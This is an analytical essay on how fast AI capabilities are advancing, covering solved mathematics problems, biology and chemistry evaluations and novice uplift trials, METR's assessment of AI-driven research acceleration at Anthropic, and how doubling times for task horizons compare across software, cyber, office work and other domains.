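The broadest measure of progress in mathematics is a count of solved open problems rather than a benchmark score. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had recently been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. These solutions include some by AI alone and some by people with heavy AI help. The most famous is the November 20 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with internal Claude models.

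Thirty-two in half a year is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the average since 1992, which was below one a year.

Ranking by mentions has an important advantage over counting solved problems, since an obscure problem may have stayed open only because nobody tried to solve it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's Erdős site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and the site hadn't yet recorded it. Bloom adds that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved had been forgotten and needed a small change to a well-known technique. Neglect can't explain progress on a problem that hundreds of papers discuss, because the people writing those papers would have liked to solve it.

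Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance, however, because they favour older problems, problems in large fields and problems that other results depend on. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, using criteria such as fame and how much a solution would affect other fields. ProofAtlas warns that the result isn't an expert consensus. Still, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems. AI has therefore been solving many leading problems by two quite different rankings, so the finding doesn't depend on an unusual choice of list.

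Counterexamples were a minority of AI results in two analyses, even though a machine can search for them by trying huge numbers of cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, for the October release.

The count of solved problems is much weaker as a measure of how fast AI itself improved. If many famous problems are similarly difficult, the count can surge while ability rises steadily, as the score on a single benchmark can. A 16-fold rise could come from a model only moderately better than its predecessor.

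People have also been putting more open problems to AI models, so the rise in solutions may partly reflect more attempts. No company was giving a model thousands of open problems in 2023, and few mathematicians would have thought it worth the cost. Counts of newly registered software flaws have the same difficulty. It matters less for the most famous problems, which people certainly tried on earlier models, than for lesser-known ones.

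The ranking may also undercount problems solved in the past. Papers stop discussing a problem as open once somebody solves it, so a problem solved in 1995 has had 30 fewer years to collect mentions than one solved in 2026. Unless the ranking allows for this, it will tend to make earlier decades look slower than they were. But for the best year before 2026 to match the current rate, the ranking would have to have missed 15 of every 16 problems solved that year, which is hard to believe. Mathematics is moving faster, even though nobody can convert the count into a doubling time for AI ability.

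### Written tests in biology and chemistry

Laboratory science has no comparable list of solved problems. The longest public series of test results comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

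AISI reports scores relative to these baselines. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts, and by 2025 they scored about 60% above them. Their share of correct answers rose from roughly 23% to 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly. The relative figures are hard to compare between subjects, because a perfect score would be 163% above the baseline in biology but only 108% above it in chemistry. A model with the same percentage of correct answers in both would look better at biology.

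Models scored about 23% in 2022, passed 38% at the beginning of 2024 and reached about 61% in 2025. In log-odds, the first gain is about 0.7 and the second about 0.9, over periods of similar length. These three rough points suggest fairly steady progress, without the near doubling of pace that Epoch found in its general index from 2024. The dates are too vague to rule out a modest speed-up, and one benchmark could easily differ from the average. But this series doesn't support a claim that progress in biology is accelerating sharply.

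AISI also tested skills closer to laboratory work. In one set of questions, the model helps someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Another set adds pictures, such as a photograph of a petri dish or an instrument reading, because a beginner may not know how to describe what has happened. In a third task, the model writes a full protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

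| AISI test | Expert score | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Models passed experts at the beginning of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from text | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | First model passed experts in mid-2024 |
| Writing protocols | No percentage given | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Models passed experts in mid-2025 |

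The best models scored almost 90% above the experts on text troubleshooting, or about 83% if the expert baseline is 44%. This test may therefore have little room left to measure improvement. The dates in the table suggest that models became good at answering questions before they could interpret what a beginner sees in the laboratory. But as with the comparison between cyber and biology, this order depends partly on how difficult AISI made each test.

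*Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 322 troubleshooting questions that combine text and images. The questions focus on practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

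That result dates from the spring of 2025, about 17 months before GPT-6 Astra, and AISI's published series stops in October 2025. Both show that models had overtaken specialists on written questions by then, but neither covers the period in which cyber and mathematics results jumped. Biology scores may well have jumped too.

### What happens at the bench

Researchers measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what people achieve, because a high test score doesn't show how much a model helps a person. They give two groups the same work, one with a model and the other with only the internet.

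The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 54%. If 5% had succeeded, it would be about 20%. The effect is large in either case, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

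But a written protocol still has to be carried out in a laboratory. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard practical tasks, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked AI, so the studies don't show how much the model helped. The link with heavier use is also ambiguous. The advice may have worked, or persistent people may have both asked more questions and taken more care with the experiment.

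The results were more modest in a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who worked on five laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use the AI models of the time or a group that had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

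The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

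These models were from roughly the same generation as o3, which had already outscored nearly all the virologists on the written test. So by mid-2025, scores had improved much more than any hands-on benefit that a trial of this size could detect. This may be because novices don't know what to ask, don't recognise a mistake early enough to mention it, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. The trial can't show how much each factor contributed.

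The study also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on its main measure. Because so few people finish the whole sequence, reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that the models made no difference. It provides no evidence about the models of late 2026.

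It is therefore unknown whether hands-on uplift has risen as fast as test scores. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with similar novices and newer models, and include a control group without AI each time. Even then, two trials as uncertain as this one could establish an increase only if the multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.4, for example from 1.4 to 3.4. Laboratory trials also take months to prepare, run and publish. Written tests are quick enough to repeat as new models appear, so nearly all the trend data in biology and chemistry come from them.

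## Progress in software and AI research

AI research is especially important among the high-stakes domains because AI models that help build better successors can speed up progress in all the others. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research would fit many years of progress at the current rate into months. Software belongs in the same domain because AI researchers do most of their experiments by writing and running code.

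Whether such a loop keeps going depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were before. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next one takes 8 months and the one after that a little over 5. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the wait stays at 12 months. If each takes twice as much work, the next wait grows to 16 months.

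### Tests of AI research

Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The speedup therefore doubled about every 2.7 months between the two models. The improvement looks smaller when measured by running time, which Opus 4 cut by two-thirds and Mythos Preview cut by 98%. Speedups on real training runs would probably be much smaller, because engineers have usually already removed the obvious waste from the code.

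Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The score can rise by at most another 24 points. More broadly, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, which made it less confident in its judgement of how much AI was speeding up research, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

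METR's older task suite has only seven eight-hour research problems, and they can hardly separate the best models any more. The best models now have a time horizon of about 40 hours. If success falls with task length as gradually as in the worked example for METR's curve, a model with that horizon completes about 80% of eight-hour tasks.

The NanoGPT speedrun has no maximum score, so it can keep measuring improvement. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to separate the contributions made by people from those made by agents. METR also used the speedrun to study its "expenditure horizon", the point at which agents become more expensive than people. But The Decoder points out that the expenditure horizon study measures only AI working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant.

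### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them have risen rapidly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites the first two estimates in the table, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the later ones.

| Model in use | Time of estimate | Productivity compared with no AI |
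|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A few months before October | About 6 times |
| Best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times (average) |

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal surveys, treated the figure as very weak evidence. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey for its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

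There is also good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet Todd notes that they greatly overestimated how much it helped them. In a follow-up that METR (2026) published in February, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. The real gain could be much larger, because the experiment lost some of the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Both trials predate the models that Anthropic's staff were rating in October, so they are better evidence about how people misjudge AI's help than about how much it helps now.

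AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of the work. For example, suppose someone uses AI to build a chart-drawing tool in one hour instead of three. If the tool wasn't worth three hours of work, they gained less than the two hours they appear to have saved. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

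### Why faster coding need not speed research equally

Even an accurate estimate of how much faster people code would not give the speed of research. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 hours on work that AI doesn't affect, such as choosing experiments and working out what the results mean. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes two hours instead of 20. The same week's work now takes 22 hours, so the researcher is only 40/22, or about 1.8, times as fast. In general:

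total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If half the work is affected, a hundredfold speed-up in coding would give a total speed-up of 1.98, and even instant coding could not give more than 2. Applying the tenfold speed-up to 80% of the work instead of half would raise the total to almost 3.6. To become 12 times as productive in this sense, a researcher would need AI to speed up at least 92% of the job.

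The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when coding takes less time, they may run experiments they would once have skipped. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that this had happened, and that people used to leave many ideas untried because each took a day or two to implement.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR tries to allow for this kind of change. The starting point is a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Kwa uses a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

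Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time spent on coding. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays constant, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Output therefore doubles if researchers spend a third of their time coding, and rises by a factor of 2.8 if they spend half. For the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up on half the work, the formula gives √10, or about 3.2, instead of 1.8. The extra output comes from using the saved time to write more code, on the assumption that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

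A commenter on Kwa's post calculated that if extra code can't make up for that shortage at all, researchers who had spent half their time coding would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code. The actual increase was about eightfold, so either extra code has some value by itself, or much of it is padding or waste. Anthropic concedes part of the second explanation, calling eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. If useful code rose only fourfold, Kwa's formula gives a gain of 2 for someone who codes half the time. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

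When a company's researchers work faster, its progress speeds up by less than they do. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still need a week of computing, and part of the improvement in each new model comes from larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers are faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that if AI helped as much as making every employee four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other speeds, each doubling of the staff's speed raises the pace of progress by about a third. A true twelvefold gain would then make progress about 2.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would require staff to work five to six times as fast. The twelvefold poll result is therefore less at odds with a rough doubling of progress than it first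 appears, though the relationship between staff speed and progress is itself a guess.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for the effect in the company's own records. METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, headcount, and spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

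According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's scores for them. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. AI companies including Anthropic have given METR model access and the tokens to run its evaluations, but outsiders could hardly do this kind of work without some help from the company they study.

The three most important unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. To place them on a timeline with released models, METR could use the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which avoids mixing release dates with completion dates.

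METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and METR's is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale, such as how task difficulty is distributed. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a modest gain if the remaining questions are slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the slope ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about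 equally well.

METR also drew on the interviews and internal records to reach its overall conclusion. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval. It suggests that progress very likely accelerated, but a 30% speed-up and a tripling would have very different consequences for anyone trying to prepare.

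### A jump or a lasting change of pace

In the spring, the evidence for an acceleration was mostly one strong model, Mythos Preview, and Todd doubted that a single data point could establish a new trend. A one-off jump can look like a faster pace for a while. Suppose a company normally gains ten points a year on some index, then one year gains an extra nine in a single jump. It finishes that year 19 points up, the same as if its pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one. After another year, it would be 29 points up if the jump was a one-off, or 38 if the faster pace had lasted.

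The newer models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue for a jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR thinks the unreleased models that followed make a lasting change more likely, but those three models cover only a few months and all come from one company.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with the industry's best models. METR lists this among the limits of its estimate, since the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had been gaining ten ECI points a year while the industry's best models gained 14, a rise to 19 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but less than 1.4 times the industry's. Epoch's public index fits this explanation fairly well, because its frontier was still close to the straight-line trend for reasoning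 models when GPT-6 Astra appeared in September.

However, catching up can't explain gains beyond the frontier. Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch's index in June, and according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the three internal models are better than any the public has seen. The slow early period probably explains some, but not all, of the high slope ratio. We can't tell how much from public releases, because they leave out the models that make the recent trend steep.

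The AECI also covers mainly tasks that are easy to check. Progress on these may be faster than progress in research as a whole, where much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth trying. METR therefore limits its claim that the pace of progress doubled to well-specified tasks. These include much of what makes models useful in cyberattack and software, but the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models also began improving twice as fast at choosing research questions.

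### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power each year, as it did before October 2025. Steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up enough. Todd had raised that possibility in the spring, and METR had Anthropic's training records to check it against.

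If compute did not cause the speedup, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total did. If, for example, growth in compute provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and continued at the same rate, the other half would have to become 2.8 times as fast for the total to become 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9).

METR thinks AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. With a slope ratio of 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers, with some early signs of more independent work. METR believes other causes played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

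The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and the evidence that METR could publish is not enough to establish it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is convincing against a single breakthrough but less so against hiring, because a company that keeps expanding its research staff faster than before could also keep progressing faster. METR could examine the hiring explanation because it had headcount data, but readers have much less evidence.

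Spending makes it even harder to tell how much of the progress comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not higher spending on staff, experiments and the computing power that runs Anthropic's AI agents. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, puts AI companies' use of their own models at something like 10,000 times the compute available to ordinary users. If a company runs ten times as many agents, the extra progress could be credited to AI or to the bigger budget. Better agents could keep speeding up research on the same budget, whereas gains from running more of them would last only while spending kept rising or agents kept getting cheaper.

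The interviews give some direct evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration, since researchers described experiments they would not have run without it. But measuring how much those experiments improved the models would require a comparison with similar research done without AI. Anthropic has no such control group, and to create one it would have to ask some researchers to give up their main tool for months. METR's conclusion that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration seems reasonable, but its 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that progress sped up.

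### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material was redacted and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to fit it together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

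Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That danger is real, but redaction also lets the company that benefits from secrecy decide how much of the evidence others may see. McCandlish promised that, in the following weeks, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

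An earlier Anthropic estimate shows that a company's public report can omit important details. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to Brinsa. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

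The redactions also cover much of the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public report.

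## Comparing the pace of different domains

METR found that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster on well-specified tasks, but this doesn't show whether progress is concentrated in high-stakes domains. To find out, researchers have to compare several domains over the same period, and the obvious way is to estimate a doubling time for each. Such estimates now exist for cyber tasks, software, contest mathematics and ordinary office work. A shorter doubling time doesn't always mean faster progress, even though the figures are all in months and look easy to compare.

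### METR's nine benchmarks

The first broad attempt was METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR estimated 50% time horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Each benchmark had scores for many frontier models and some indication of how long its tasks take people.

When a benchmark published results for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR could estimate both a model's horizon and the slope b, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Other benchmarks published only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tested this method on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates,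 and usually within 25%.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are rougher than in METR's main work. For MATH, a set of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 questions and used those times. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Kwa assumed 8, 20 or 40 minutes depending on difficulty, based on how long similar problems had taken when Kwa was preparing for job interviews.

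| Domain | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | No headline figure | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None |

METR's own software suite was in the middle of the top group. Its horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled roughly every four months. On practice papers for the AIME, an American school math contest, the horizon doubled about every three months. So the software trend was not an outlier, and skills with no obvious link to severe harm were improving about as quickly.

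Computer use was about two years behind. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two benchmarks for it, had found that more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place. Better tools might fix that quickly. But METR noted that models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so misplaced clicks may not be the whole explanation.

The self-driving figure is an outlier, and it comes from a different method. METR used data that Tesla owners had submitted, and counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. Owners might switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo hadn't published the necessary data, so the 20-month figure describes Tesla's product and not the frontier of self-driving. The study also used a robotics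 benchmark, but driving is the only physical skill with a rate in its main findings.

The study has a large gap as evidence about concentration because, apart from the security tasks in METR's own suite, it covered neither cyberattacks nor laboratory work. METR listed a test of each, CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA, as ideas for later. It also warned that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out slower fields. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

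### Cyber and software

AISI has since compared cyber, a high-stakes domain, directly with software, the domain closest to it. It estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and calculated one of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Both figures are for 80% horizons, and both trends begin with the first reasoning models in late 2024.

Progress looks slightly slower in cyber than in software, but the difference is too small to mean much. The software figure falls within the range AISI gets for cyber when it leaves out one model at a time. The two organisations also tested slightly different sets of models. Until early 2026, this comparison showed no sign that AI was improving faster at hacking than at the programming skills hacking depends on.

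The token budgets differed, however. METR let models use tokens until their performance levelled off, while AISI's low cap limits newer models most. With AISI's larger budget, the cyber doubling time might be only about 2.9 months. That change in test settings alone would reverse the order, making cyber clearly faster than software.

Claude Mythos Preview may also be evidence that progress is concentrated in certain domains. It scored far above AISI's cyber trend, but including it in METR's results only shortens the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. Taken at face value, the model was a bigger leap in cyber than in software. But it was at the limit of what METR could measure reliably, so METR's tasks may have been too short to show an equally large leap in software.

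### Fast doublings and slow gains

In a study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found an even shorter doubling time than either of these. They had 41 models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A rating of seven or more out of nine meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

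On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The team calculated that the length of task models could do at a given success rate was doubling every 2.7 months. By that measure, progress would be faster in office work than in hacking, where AISI's doubling time is 4.7 months. But the team also estimated that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, which sounds much slower.

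Both numbers are correct, and the slope explains how they fit together. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by b each time a task gets twice as long. Suppose that better training raises a model's log-odds by 1 on every task in a year, which takes it from 50% to 73% on the tasks it used to complete half the time. If b is 1, the model can now manage tasks twice as long at its old success rate, so the horizon has doubled once. If b is 0.25, the horizon has doubled four times. The doubling times are 12 months and 3 months, though the model improved equally on every task. In general:

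doubling time in months = 12 × b / (yearly gain in log-odds)

Long office tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than short ones. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 for each doubling, compared with METR's average slope of 0.6. A small improvement therefore greatly lengthens the time horizon for office tasks. In its 2025 study, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25, because length was then too weakly linked to difficulty for a horizon to be meaningful. It dropped video questions for this reason, and would probably have dropped the office tasks too.

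We can see how much this matters by taking tasks that a model in each domain now completes half the time and calculating how often its successor a year later would complete them.

| Domain | Doubling time | Success rate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.7 months | 59% |
| Software (METR's suite) | About 4 months | 86% |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | 63% |

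The self-driving calculation assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, as METR did. AI improved more than seven times as fast at office work as Tesla's software did at driving when measured by doubling time, but Tesla's software improved slightly more when measured by success rate.

The same conflict appears within the office study when the raters apply stricter standards to the same set of answers.

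| Standard | Task length doubles every | Failure rate halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| At least as good as an average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

At the strictest standard, progress is fastest when measured by doubling time and slowest when measured by the change in success rates. Mertens and colleagues prefer the change in success rates because, when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, an increase too small to automate anything new would still give an extremely short doubling time.

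Success rates also have problems as a common unit. As with the benchmarks in Epoch's index, some tests turn a small gain in ability into a large jump in the score. If some raters grade carelessly and give nearly random verdicts, measured gains shrink and the curve flattens by a similar proportion. The success rate then understates progress, but the doubling time hardly changes because it depends on the ratio between the gains and the curve's slope. Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve without shrinking the gains, which makes the doubling time too short. Mertens and colleagues found that people would typically have to misjudge the length of a task by a factor of 5.5 for such errors to explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's, so most of the flatness is probably real.

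METR's computer-use estimate is vulnerable to this problem because METR had to assume the slope. If the true slope on OSWorld were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same rise in scores would mean roughly twice as many doublings. Computer use would then appear to be improving about twice as fast as software, instead of at a similar pace.

### Freelance projects, professional documents and games

Some domains have no doubling time. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, 3D models, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work per project. Experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

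When the benchmark was released, the best agent met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a gain of about 2 in log-odds, compared with about 1.8 in a year on METR's software tasks. By this measure, AI was improving faster at freelance work than at software.

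But the testers had also improved the scaffold. The newer agents could operate professional programs through the screen, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Opus 4.8, tested in the new setup with the $50 budget, scored 8.3%. The rise therefore reflects better models, a better scaffold and larger budgets, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

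The Center for AI Safety concluded that the index has no time horizon, because success didn't fall as projects got longer and if anything rose slightly. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. In domains like this, task length is a poor measure of what AI can do.

The same team found that AI graders can also distort a trend. It built an AI judge to replace the human experts and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models, which had an average success rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while the human experts gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores showed a sharp acceleration that was mostly grading error. Trends in two domains may therefore differ only because one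 uses AI graders and the other uses people or a program that checks the answer.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI explains that an expert ranks the model's document against a human professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores have risen roughly linearly over time. In the paper's updated results, the top model beat or tied the professional about 74% of the time.

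The contrast between linear growth on professional documents and exponential growth in METR's software horizons may come entirely from the choice of axis. Lewis has shown that METR's results also look close to linear if you plot the percentage of tasks each model completes, apart from a steeper stretch since 2024. Every extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Professional documents and software could therefore be improving at the same pace.

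The latest GDPval results come from a different version of the test, so they can't be added to the old series. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer and more complex projects. The models are only about two months apart, so progress hasn't stopped. The computer use data has a similar break. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score about 73% on OSWorld 2, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, but METR used an older test, so the scores can't be used to tell whether computer use has made up any of its two-year lag.

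AI has also improved very fast in domains that nobody considers dangerous. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Sudden jumps aren't unique to hacking, though a jump in hacking ability is alarming because of the harm hacking can do.

### Does capability have equal steps?

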